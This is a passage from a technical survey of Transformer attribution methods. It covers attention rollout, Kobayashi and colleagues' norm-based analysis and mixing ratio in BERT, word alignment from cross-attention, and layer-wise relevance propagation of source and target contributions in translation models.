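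Rollout's second assumption is that an attention weight measures how much a token contributes. The equation $V_{l+1} = (A + I)V_l$ omits the value and output matrices, which can lengthen one token's vector and shrink another's before the weights apply. It also omits layer normalization and the feed-forward network. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 1 adds less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 20, but rollout gives the first token nine times as much credit for that layer's attention.

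## 2020–2021: Kobayashi et al. measure the vectors that attention adds up

Attention rollout still ignores the lengths of the vectors that attention adds up. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed scoring each token by its attention weight and the length of its vector together. The paper calls this norm-based analysis, after the norm, or length, of a vector.

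### From weights to weighted vectors

For a single head, the output for token $i$ is

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,(x_j W^V + b^V)\Big)\, W^O$$

Here the vectors are rows, $b^V$ is a learned offset that some implementations include, and $W^O$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to this head. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so $W^O$ can move inside the sum:

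$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

This is exact. The transformed vector $f(x_j)$ is what token $j$ would add to the output if its weight were 1. Norm-based analysis scores the token by the length of what it actually adds:

$$\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{i,j}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Suppose a translation model is about to produce *book*, and one cross-attention head divides its weight among three source tokens:

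| Source token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Norm-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| end-of-sentence token | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Buch | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| gelesen | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The end-of-sentence token has by far the highest attention weight but adds the shortest vector. *Buch* adds the longest vector, with less than a third of the end-of-sentence token's attention weight.

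A layer has several heads, each with its own $f$. To score a token for the whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add its weighted vectors from all the heads and then take the length of the sum. The order matters because vectors from different heads can partly cancel. If one head adds (1, 0) for a token and another adds (−0.8, 0), the token changes the layer's output by only (0.2, 0), a vector of length 0.2. Adding the two lengths instead would give 1.8.

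The offset $b^V$ makes norm-based analysis slightly inaccurate. Because attention weights sum to 1, the offset always adds the same vector, $b^V W^O$, to the attention output. Norm-based analysis divides this vector among the tokens in proportion to their weights, although the vector does not depend on any of them.

Kobayashi and colleagues compare attention weights to gradients. If $b = ka$, the gradient of $b$ with respect to $a$ is $k$, however large $a$ is. In an attention head, $k$ corresponds to the attention weight and $a$ to the transformed vector. Like gradient saliency, the weight alone therefore does not reflect the size of the vector it multiplies.

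Brunner and colleagues had already tried to correct attention weights with effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output once the head multiplies them by the transformed vectors. Effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for short texts, whereas norm-based scores differ from attention weights for texts of any length. Effective attention also ignores the vectors' magnitudes.

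### Special tokens and frequent words in BERT

If all transformed vectors had the same length, norm-based scores would rank tokens exactly as attention weights do. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the lengths in BERT-base, a Transformer encoder with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, trained mainly to fill in masked words. They used 992 sequences from Wikipedia, averaging 122 tokens each. Each sequence has two paragraphs, with a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph.

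The standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged 22% of their mean. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The vectors that enter the heads vary less in length, with a standard deviation of about 12% of the mean, because the previous layer normalizes them. Most of the variation comes from the value and output matrices, which stretch vectors more in some directions than in others.

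The lengths of the vectors matter most for special tokens. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that separator tokens receive large attention weights in BERT, and that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions of masked words. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when nothing in the text is relevant to the head's function, so that the head has little effect. This works only if the vector added for the separator is very short, and attention weights don't measure its length.

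Kobayashi and colleagues found that it does add little. The classification token, the separators, periods and commas all had large weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short. They also computed the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector:

| Type of token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
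| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

For separators, large weights tend to go with short vectors, which largely offset them. For ordinary words, weight and vector length are almost unrelated.

The separator, the comma and the period are among the 30 most frequent of BERT's roughly 30,000 words, so Kobayashi and colleagues asked whether frequent words in general have short vectors. They ranked words from most to least frequent and averaged weights and lengths over all heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with length and 0.06 with weight. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Rarer words thus tend to have longer vectors, and words such as *the* contribute less to the output of BERT's attention than one would expect from their weights. This makes sense for a model that fills in missing words, since common words are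 seldom useful clues.

The finding about separators agrees with the experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which changing the weights made little difference to the predictions. The finding about frequent words has no such check, because Kobayashi and colleagues did not remove words to see whether BERT's output changed.

### Two steps at which to read an alignment

The same method can extract word alignments from cross-attention. Kobayashi and colleagues trained five German-to-English Transformers from different random starting values and averaged their results. Each model had six decoder layers with four heads per layer, and the training data was Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings. Using forced decoding, they aligned each English word with the German word that had either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. They then compared these alignments with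 the 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs that Ding and colleagues had used.

They tried this at both the output step, which produces the English word, and the input step, which takes it in:

$$\underset{j}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert \ \text{(output step)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underset{j}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \lVert \alpha_{i+1,j} f(x_j) \rVert \ \text{(input step)}$$

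Kobayashi et al. tried both because earlier and later layers differed. In one example sentence, the decoder had just taken *a* as input and was about to produce *student*. Heads in the earlier layers gave high scores to *ein*, the translation of *a*, while heads in the later layers gave high scores to *Schüler*, the translation of *student*.

The table gives the alignment error rates (AER):

| Method | Output step | Input step |
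|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Vector norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention weights, average AER of all layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Vector norms, average AER of all layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |

For comparison, the statistical tool fast-align had an AER of 28.4, and GIZA++, an older and slower statistical tool, had 21.0. Ding and colleagues' smoothed gradients had 36.4.

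Norms are better than weights in every row, but the choice of step matters more. Replacing weights with norms lowers the best layer's AER by 6.3 points at the output step and 4.8 points at the input step. Moving from the output step to the input step lowers it by 17.9 points for weights and 16.4 for norms. Most of the drop from 47.7 (weights at the output step) to 25.0 (norms at the input step) therefore comes from changing the step.

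Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight heads per layer. At the output step, the AER was 49.3 for weights and 43.4 for norms. At the input step, it was 38.7 for weights and 26.3 for norms. The AER for weights also became erratic, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points between training runs, compared with 1.9 for norms. This difference in stability is a better argument for norms than their 4.8-point gain in the four-head models, because it suggests that results from norms depend less on the particular training run.

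### Why the input step gives better alignments

*Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* independently arrived at the input step, using only attention weights. Moving from the output step to the input step lowered the AER from 33.3 to 20.9 on the same German-English test set, from 27.5 to 17.1 for French-English, from 33.6 to 27.4 for Romanian-English, and from 36.9 to 28.1 for Chinese-English.

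The paper's first reason is that the attention weights can depend on the word itself only at the input step. Its second is that the decoder's vectors mainly represent the word it has just taken in, especially in the lower layers. To test this, the researchers trained a small network to map each decoder vector back to a word embedding, then checked which word in the sentence was nearest. They could identify more than 98% of the input words from every layer, but at most 83.5% of the output words from any layer.

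Accurate alignment still depends on choosing the right layer. At the input step, the six layers had AERs of 31.5, 22.7, 20.9, 55.7, 80.5 and 81.5. When the researchers averaged the weights of all layers before extracting links, the input step did worse than the output step, with an AER of 54.7 against 40.9.

Both groups found a way to choose the layer without human alignments. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* uses a second model that translates in the opposite direction, and picks the pair of layers whose alignments agree best. For German and English, this correctly selected the third layer in both models. Kobayashi and colleagues chose the layer with the longest weighted vectors, which had an AER of 25.0 at the input step, as good as the best layer, but 83.0 at the output step. They didn't explain the difference, but it is probably because this layer links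 the word the decoder has just read to its German counterpart. The output step assigns that link to the next word instead, which would put nearly every alignment off by one.

The experiments that produced 20.9 and 25.0 differ in other ways, so these results don't show that plain weights beat norms. Even for weights at the output step, the two groups got 33.3 and 47.7, although they used the same model configuration and training corpus. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* cites a third result of 32.6, from a 2019 study. One possible cause of the differences is the handling of the end-of-sentence token. Kobayashi and colleagues counted an English word as unaligned when this token had the highest score, whereas they believe that earlier studies had removed the token.

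*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) tests how much this token matters. Using Kobayashi and colleagues' implementation, Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the attention weights on the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark to zero before extracting alignments. This lowered the AER from 47.7 to 39.3 at the output step and from 29.8 to 23.5 at the input step. Both results are slightly better than those for norms, although this method ignores the vectors' lengths.

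So much of the advantage of norms in this test may come from discounting one or two tokens at the end of the sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the end-of-sentence token has value vectors of almost zero length, which lets the model limit how much it takes from the source. Norms still have a practical advantage, because nobody has to decide which tokens to exclude. In one of five training runs, the model had shrunk the vector of the final punctuation mark instead, and norms reflect such differences automatically.

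The input step has a more serious drawback for attribution. When the decoder takes in *read*, it is predicting *the*. A high score for *gelesen* at this step shows that the decoder has matched *read* with its German counterpart, but not why the model produced *read* one step earlier. Ferrando and Costa-jussà raise this objection and use the output step to analyze predictions, despite its higher AER. Norms at the input step therefore align words well, but the relevant result for attribution is the smaller improvement at the output step, from 47.7 to 41.4.

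### Layer normalization as a sum

The attention block also contains a residual connection and layer normalization. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) extended norm-based analysis to both.

The residual connection is easy to include because it adds the vector $x_i$, which belongs to token $i$. Layer normalization is harder because it divides by the standard deviation of the combined vector, which generally isn't the sum of the standard deviations of the vectors that were added.

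Let $y = \sum_j y_j$ be the vector that enters layer normalization, where $y_j$ is the part that comes from token $j$. The mean causes no trouble, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means: $m(y) = \sum_j m(y_j)$. The standard deviation $s(y)$ is one number, which we can read off after running the model on the text. If we hold it at that value, the division applies equally to every part:

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

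Suppose $y$ = (3, 1), the learned factors $\gamma$ are 1 and the offsets $\beta$ are 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the output is (1, −1). Suppose also that (2.5, −0.5) came from the token itself through the residual connection, and (0.5, 1.5) came from other tokens through attention. Each part has a mean of 1. Subtracting that mean from each part and dividing by the standard deviation of $y$ gives (1.5, −1.5) for the token itself and (−0.5, 0.5) for the other tokens. These add up to the output, (1, −1).

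If we had normalized each part with its own standard deviation, we would have got (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which add up to zero.

With this step, the output of the whole attention block becomes a sum of one vector per token, plus a constant:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j g_y\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)\Big) + g_y(x_i) + \beta$$

The sum is exact for the text that the model has just processed. It does not predict what the block would do with a different text, because removing a token changes both the attention weights and $s(y)$. In the example, removing the vector from the other tokens leaves (2.5, −0.5) as the input to layer normalization. Its standard deviation is 1.5, and the output is still (1, −1), even though the removed vector was nonzero. This is an extreme case, since a vector with two unequal entries can only normalize to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). With longer vectors, layer normalization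 still partly compensates for whatever is missing.

### The mixing ratio

Kobayashi and colleagues used this decomposition to measure how much of a token's new vector comes from the other tokens. They collected the vectors into two groups. The context vector $c_i$ is the sum of everything that comes from other tokens. The preserved vector $p_i$ is what comes from token $i$ itself, through the residual connection and through its attention to itself. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

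$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert p_i \rVert}$$

In the example, $c_i$ = (−0.5, 0.5) has a length of about 0.71 and $p_i$ = (1.5, −1.5) has a length of about 2.12, so the mixing ratio is 0.71/(0.71 + 2.12), or 25%.

They computed the ratio in five ways on the 992 Wikipedia sequences, including more of the attention block as they went. They tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a model of the same design with a different training procedure. The averages over all tokens and layers, in percent, were:

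| What the ratio is based on | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Vector norms in attention | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection counted as half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Vector norms, with the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Vector norms, with the residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Other tokens contribute 84% to 97% of a new vector when attention is measured alone, but only 16% to 19% when the complete attention block is measured.

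Attention rollout makes the assumption in the third row, which overstates the influence of other tokens by more than a factor of two in an average layer of these models. The ratio varies too widely for a single correction to fix rollout. In BERT-base, it ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% for individual tokens and layers.

The average ratio hardly depended on the text or the training run. For BERT-base, it was between 18.3% and 18.8% on all four datasets, which also included film reviews and news. Across 25 BERT-base models with different random starting values, the average was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The ratio depended more on model size. It was 14.9% in BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and 37.3% in BERT-tiny, which has two.

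### Why attention adds so little

The residual connection adds the incoming vector to the attention output without scaling either, so a ratio near 20% means that the attention output is much shorter than the incoming vector. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the value and output matrices shrink vectors. Treating all heads as if they had the same weights, they estimated that these matrices multiply the length of a random vector by an average of 0.88 across the layers of BERT-base and 0.80 across those of BERT-large. In BERT-tiny, the factor was 1.86, which fits its higher mixing ratio.

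RoBERTa-base is an exception. Its estimated factor was 1.30, which means its matrices lengthen vectors, yet its mixing ratio was the second lowest of the eight models of different types and sizes. Something else must keep its attention output short. Kobayashi and colleagues also point to the cancellation between weights and lengths found in 2020. When a head puts most of its weight on a separator with a short vector, little weight is left for the longer vectors.

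Layer normalization lowers the ratio further, from 22.3% to 18.8% in BERT-base. Kobayashi et al. attribute this to the learned factors $\gamma$, which seem to shrink the entries that matter most in the attention output. But in RoBERTa-large, layer normalization barely changes the ratio, from 19.8% to 19.7%.

The low ratios may explain why several groups had disabled many attention heads, or replaced their weights with equal ones, without losing much accuracy. They are also consistent with BERT's training, where most tokens are unmasked and the best strategy for those is to keep the original word.

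Masked tokens have to rely on the context, and their ratio was higher. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, it was 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% for all tokens.

The mixing ratio also varies with word frequency. In BERT-base, its correlation with frequency rank was −0.54, so rare words tend to keep more of their own vectors and frequent words tend to take in more context. The correlation was stronger in BERT-large (−0.71), absent in BERT-medium, and reversed in the smaller models (0.19 to 0.42). Kobayashi and colleagues take this as a sign that only large models learn the pattern. The 2020 finding that frequent words have short transformed vectors came from BERT-base alone, so it may not hold for small models either.

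### What a vector's length leaves out

Norm-based analysis measures each vector's length but ignores its direction. Suppose three tokens add the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). Their lengths are 3, 3 and 1, so norm-based analysis ranks the third token last. But the first two vectors cancel, so the output is (0, 1), the vector the third token added.

The right scores are debatable. Removing the first two vectors together changes nothing, which suggests they should score zero. But removing only one of them changes the output a lot, to (−3, 1) or (3, 1), which suggests they should score high. Norms give them high scores. Measuring how far each vector extends in the direction of the output instead gives the three vectors scores of 0, 0 and 1.

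The mixing ratio avoids part of the problem because it measures the length of $c_i$, the sum of the vectors from all other tokens, which is short if those vectors cancel one another. But the ratio still ignores the angle between $c_i$ and $p_i$. In the example with a ratio of 25%, the context vector (−0.5, 0.5) pointed in the opposite direction to the output (1, −1), so the other tokens shortened the output even though the ratio attributed a quarter of it to them.

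Such conflicts seem to be common in real models. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the cosine between a token's projected value vector and the output vector averages about 0.012 and is spread around zero. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A long vector is therefore about as likely to oppose the output as to support it.

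Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, found a similar spread in the directions of BERT's transformed vectors, especially in the first layers, even though the attention block outputs they make up all point in roughly the same direction. If the transformed vectors were nearly parallel, length alone might be a good measure.

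Their second objection is that the Euclidean norm squares every entry of a vector. In BERT and similar models, a few entries are far larger than the rest, so they dominate the score. For example, the norm of (10, 0, 0) is 10, almost twice the norm of (3, 3, 3), which is about 5.2, although the absolute values of their entries add up to 10 and 9. Ferrando and colleagues replaced the norm with a distance from the output vector, which takes direction into account and avoids the squaring.

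Norm-based scores cover one layer at a time, so unlike rollout, they do not trace how tokens mix across layers. A low mixing ratio in each layer can still lead to substantial mixing overall. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers had a mixing ratio of 18.8% and kept 81.2% of a token's vector, only about 8% of the original would remain along the direct path (0.812 to the power of 12). This estimate is rough because vector lengths are not true shares.

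The average mixing ratio is also low for masked tokens, at most 30% in the middle and later layers, even though BERT replaces every masked word with the same mask token and needs context to tell the missing words apart. This is partly because the vector a layer preserves already holds context from the layers below.

A vector's influence on the prediction also depends on how later layers use it, so a long vector can have no effect and a short one can be decisive. The analysis stops before the feed-forward network, and *Why bother with geometry?* (2023) describes that network's non-linear activation function as a major obstacle to decompositions of this kind. Like attention weights, norm-based scores after *She* are the same whether the prediction being explained is *has* or *read*.

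## 2021: how translation models divide their reliance between source and target

Cross-attention weights sum to 1 at every decoding step, whether or not the model needs the source sentence. A weight of 0.9 on *Buch* means *Buch* outweighs the other German tokens, but the prediction may still come mostly from the English prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argued in 2021 that links researchers had counted as alignment errors give a clue to how much the model uses the source.

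### Attention to the end of the sentence

Cross-attention often puts its largest weight on the source sentence's final punctuation mark or end-of-sentence token. Ordinary English words don't translate either of these, so the links are wrong as alignments. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the alignment errors are systematic and come mainly from attention to such uninformative source tokens.

Like separators in BERT, these tokens have value vectors close to zero. A head that puts most of its weight on them therefore adds almost nothing to the residual connection, which carries information from the target prefix.

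Suppose a model translates *Schüler* as *student*, which its vocabulary splits into *stud* and *ent*. The residual vector has a length of 4, the transformed vector of *Schüler* has a length of 5, and that of the end-of-sentence token has a length of 0.1. If the last two point in the same direction, cross-attention adds the following:

| Next token | Weight on *Schüler* | Weight on end-of-sentence token | Length of the added vector |
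|---|---|---|---|
| stud | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.02 |
| ent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

For *stud*, the source adds about as much as the residual connection. For *ent*, the source adds about a seventh as much, which makes sense because *stud* already makes *ent* likely.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this pattern across types of words. Attention to the final tokens tends to rise when the model predicts particles, postpositions and the last pieces of split words, all of which depend heavily on the target prefix.

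### Misaligned but informative

According to their paper's title, attention weights fail to align words but "largely explain model predictions". The evidence for the first claim is the AER of 47.7 for German-English at the output step. The second claim needs different evidence, because human alignments don't show what a model relied on.

That evidence comes mainly from two tests, one with added noise and one with gradient saliency. The noise test is more direct because it changes what the model computes. If attention to the final tokens reduces the influence of the source, disturbing the source should matter less at steps where the model attends to those tokens, and the prefix should matter more. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that the model uses these tokens to regulate how much each side contributes.

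Most of the results from these two tests concern a single example sentence. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* summarizes the paper as finding that attention only sometimes correlates with alignments but largely explains predictions. The first finding is better supported than the second because it is based on 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs.

The phrase "largely explain" also needs qualifying. Taken at face value, the weight of 0.9 in the example suggests that the end-of-sentence token produced *ent*. The weight is informative only if the reader knows that the token's vector is nearly zero. Even then, it suggests that the prefix mattered but not which word in it, because cross-attention has no weights for target tokens.

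Still, the example shows why an explanation can be faithful despite a poor alignment score. A human annotator would link both halves of *student* to *Schüler*. If the model produced *ent* because of *stud*, low attention to *Schüler* is accurate, but AER counts the missing link as an error. A high AER isn't evidence of faithfulness either, since random weights would also have a high AER and would explain nothing. In March 2021, Ferrando's *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)* had still described word alignment as well suited to the goal of attribution methods.

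Ferrando and Costa-jussà also proposed ways to get better alignments from the weights. One accounts for the importance of each head. Another sets the weights on the final tokens to zero, which brought the AER slightly below that of vector norms. Given their explanation of those weights, however, zeroing them removes evidence that the model was relying on the prefix, so the corrected weights reveal less about the model even though they match human alignments better.

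None of this measures the source's share of a prediction. Gradient scores can cover both the source and the prefix, but Ferrando and colleagues later pointed out that Ferrando and Costa-jussà's gradient method doesn't quantify how much each contributes relative to the other. Quantifying that requires scores that are parts of a known total.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from such a total. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to score the pixels of an image. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) adapted it to the Transformer in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*.

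The method first runs the model normally and takes the score of the highest-ranked next token, before the softmax. This score is the total relevance. LRP then moves backwards through the network. Each neuron (one entry of a vector) divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, and each of those adds up what it receives. At the input, the relevance of a token is the sum over the entries of its embedding. If no relevance disappears along the way, every layer has the same total:

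$$f = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

This is the conservation principle. It lets us set the total to 1 and read the scores as shares.

What remains is how a neuron divides its relevance. In a linear layer, input neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The simplest rule divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions. Voita and colleagues used the αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Without offsets, it is

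$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

where $z^+$ keeps only the positive contributions and $z^-$ only the negative ones. (Some papers, such as *Playing the network backward* (2026), give $\beta$ the opposite sign and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$.)

Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 has three inputs, each belonging to a different token:

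| Input from | Contribution | Simple proportion | α = 1, β = 0 | α = β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buch | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| gelesen | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| read | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every column adds up to 1. Simple proportion gives the source tokens 200% of the relevance and the prefix −100%, which can't be shares of a whole. The other two columns contain no negative scores, but the prefix token *read* gets none of the relevance in one and half of it in the other.

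Voita and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0, so they counted only positive contributions. They rejected equal values of α and β because the resulting heatmaps did not show reasonable patterns. This is a judgment of plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using as evidence of faithfulness. Counting only positive contributions also means that a token whose only effect is to make a prediction less likely can receive a score of zero.

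### From the decoder to the source sentence

Every decoder layer in a translation model also takes input from the encoder, so the layers don't form a simple stack. As relevance moves backwards through the decoder, some of it therefore passes into the encoder at each layer.

In a model with two decoder layers, suppose the prediction of *book* starts with a relevance of 1. The top layer passes 0.40 to the encoder and 0.60 to the layer below. That layer passes another 0.18 to the encoder, and the remaining 0.42 reaches *She*, *read* and *the*. The encoder then divides 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58 among the five German tokens. No decoder layer keeps its full relevance, but the input tokens still share a total of 1. The source contribution at step $t$ is the sum over the source tokens:

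$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_i R_t(x_i), \qquad R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

Here the source contribution is 58%. At the first step there is no prefix, so it is 100% by definition.

The αβ-rule does not directly fit the softmax, layer normalization or the residual connections. For these, Voita and colleagues approximated the operation by a straight line and computed the contributions from it:

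$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f(0) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, x_i$$

Each of the $n$ inputs gets its input × gradient score plus $1/n$ of the operation's output at zero. The αβ-rule then turns these values into shares.

Scaling the whole input to layer normalization leaves its output unchanged, so the input × gradient scores add up to about zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that input × gradient never conserves relevance through this step, and shows that relevance collapses in practice. The αβ-rule avoids the collapse by rescaling the positive contributions so that they add up to the full amount. The constant total is therefore partly a result of the rescaling, and it isn't evidence that the division between source and prefix is accurate.

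Later versions of LRP treat these operations differently. *XAI for Transformers* holds the attention weights and the normalization statistics fixed at their values from the forward pass, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with the standard deviation, and passes relevance only through the value vectors. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP only within attention and left out the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP (2024) also passes relevance through the softmax, queries and keys. The choice matters for translation because holding the attention weights fixed leaves out a token's effect on how much attention other tokens receive.

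### The source contribution within a sentence

Voita and colleagues trained English-French Transformers of the original size and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs. Every pair in a test set had the same source and target lengths, such as 20 and 23 tokens, so that every position had the same amount of context. They found the same patterns with sentences of 16, 25 and 29 tokens.

The source contribution falls as the translation proceeds. Voita and colleagues argue that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source tokens to use and makes fluency harder to maintain. But part of the fall could come simply from the growing number of prefix tokens. With 20 source tokens, a method that gave all available tokens equal relevance would put the source contribution at 20/21 (95%) for the second target token and 20/42 (48%) for the last. So a falling curve alone is weak evidence that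 the model changes its behaviour. The steep drop they found at the end-of-sentence token is more convincing, because the prefix has grown by only one token.

They also used entropy to measure how widely the relevance spreads across the source tokens. Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the relevance and high when many tokens share it. It rises until about two thirds of the translation is complete and then falls, but it is very high for the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token. The model apparently needs to draw on many source tokens to end the translation, even though the source as a whole contributes less at that point.

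The source's end-of-sentence token received much more relevance than any other source token, and the two tokens before it also received more than the rest. This seems to contradict Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who found that the token adds almost nothing through cross-attention, but the results may be compatible. LRP credits the original input token, which can influence the vectors of other source tokens in the encoder. Voita and colleagues also pass relevance through the softmax, so a token can get credit for taking attention away from the others. They themselves suggest that the model uses the last tokens to track the distance to the end of the sentence or to recognize its tone. The two studies used different language pairs, and neither tested these explanations against each other.

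### Misleading prefixes and training methods

The prefix in these experiments was a human translation, the model's own output or the start of an unrelated French sentence. The model relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens when the prefix was its own output than when it was a human translation. Voita and colleagues point out that machine translations tend to be simpler, with fewer rare words and less reordering.

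With an unrelated prefix, the source contribution dropped sharply at all positions, even when the prefix was a single token. Voita and colleagues interpret this as hallucination, in which a model produces fluent text that has little to do with the source. The drop fits that interpretation, but a low source contribution alone doesn't prove that the resulting words were wrong.

A possible cause is exposure bias. During standard training, the prefix always comes from a correct translation, but in use it comes from the model and may contain mistakes. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) had linked exposure bias to hallucinations on texts unlike the training data. They reduced these hallucinations with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations sampled from the model instead of predicting each word after a correct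 prefix. They did not measure whether this made the model rely less on the prefix.

Voita and colleagues did. They fine-tuned a model with minimum risk training, using 50 sampled translations per sentence together with the reference. For comparison, they trained two others with word dropout, which replaced 10% of the tokens on either the source or the target side with random ones. With unrelated prefixes, the results were:

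| Training method | Source contribution compared with standard training |
|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Higher (the highest of all) |
| Word dropout on the target side | Higher |
| Word dropout on the source side | Lower |

The dropout results are also a useful check on LRP. Random words make one side of the input less reliable during training, so the model should learn to depend on that side less. Its measured share did fall, whether dropout was applied to the source or the target. However, when the prefix was the model's own output, source-side dropout made no noticeable difference.

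When the model was given prefixes it had generated, minimum risk training concentrated relevance on fewer source tokens (lower entropy), while both kinds of dropout spread it more widely (higher entropy). A higher source contribution therefore doesn't imply that relevance is more concentrated within the source.

### Training data and training time

Voita and colleagues trained models on 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs. Models trained on more data generally had a higher source contribution and concentrated it on fewer tokens. This comparison avoids the problem with position because all models had the same number of source and prefix tokens at each step.

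Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, found a different relationship when they repeated the analysis for English paired with French, Gujarati and Kazakh. They reported a high source contribution in models trained on less data and attributed it to the lack of substantial supervision.

Differences in the experiments may explain the disagreement. Tourni and Wijaya started from language models already trained on text in each language, so their translation models could produce fluent sentences before seeing any translations. Some also learned from back-translation, in which the model translates single-language text to create artificial sentence pairs. For French and Kazakh, models trained with back-translation had a slightly higher source contribution than those trained on human translations alone, but for Gujarati they had a lower one. The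 Gujarati models barely worked, with BLEU scores between 0.4 and 2.65, so their results are weak evidence about competent translation. The effect that Voita and colleagues found from adding training data may be specific to models trained from scratch.

The two groups agree that the source contribution does not change steadily during training. In Voita and colleagues' model with 1 million sentence pairs, training had three stages:

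1. The source contribution fell, and relevance became concentrated on fewer tokens on both sides.
2. The source contribution rose, and relevance spread out again.
3. The source contribution fell slightly while the model slowly settled.

The relevance of individual tokens was already close to its final pattern after about 20,000 of roughly 57,000 training batches. *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) later described training as learning to write the target language, then to translate word by word, and then to reorder. That account fits an early fall in the source contribution followed by a rise, because a model can learn a good deal about French word sequences without using the English source.

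### One sentence and a thousand sentences

Attention to the final tokens is available for every prediction. In a single sentence, it can suggest that *ent* came from the prefix and *stud* from the source. But it doesn't give the percentage that each contributed, and because most of the noise and saliency results come from one example, it is unclear how often such suggestions are right.

LRP gives a percentage for every prediction, but Voita and colleagues did not rely on single values. In *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, an account of the work, Voita warns that LRP can be inaccurate for individual predictions, partly because it can underestimate small contributions. Voita compares only how the average contributions change between models, prefixes and stages of training, and avoids claims about absolute values, such as a typical percentage for the source.

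Averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs cancels errors that vary from one sentence to the next, but not a bias built into the rule, such as ignoring negative contributions. Averaging also hides differences between words, because the tenth token may be a noun in one sentence and an article in another. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's results for particles and closing subwords show some of what these averages hide.

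Neither study, then, provides a tested figure for how much a single prediction of *book* came from the German source sentence and how much from the target prefix *She read the*. Ferrando and colleagues cited this limit of the LRP analysis in 2022, when they proposed a method for dividing single predictions between source and prefix.

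## 2022: GlobEnc and ALTI trace input tokens through a whole encoder

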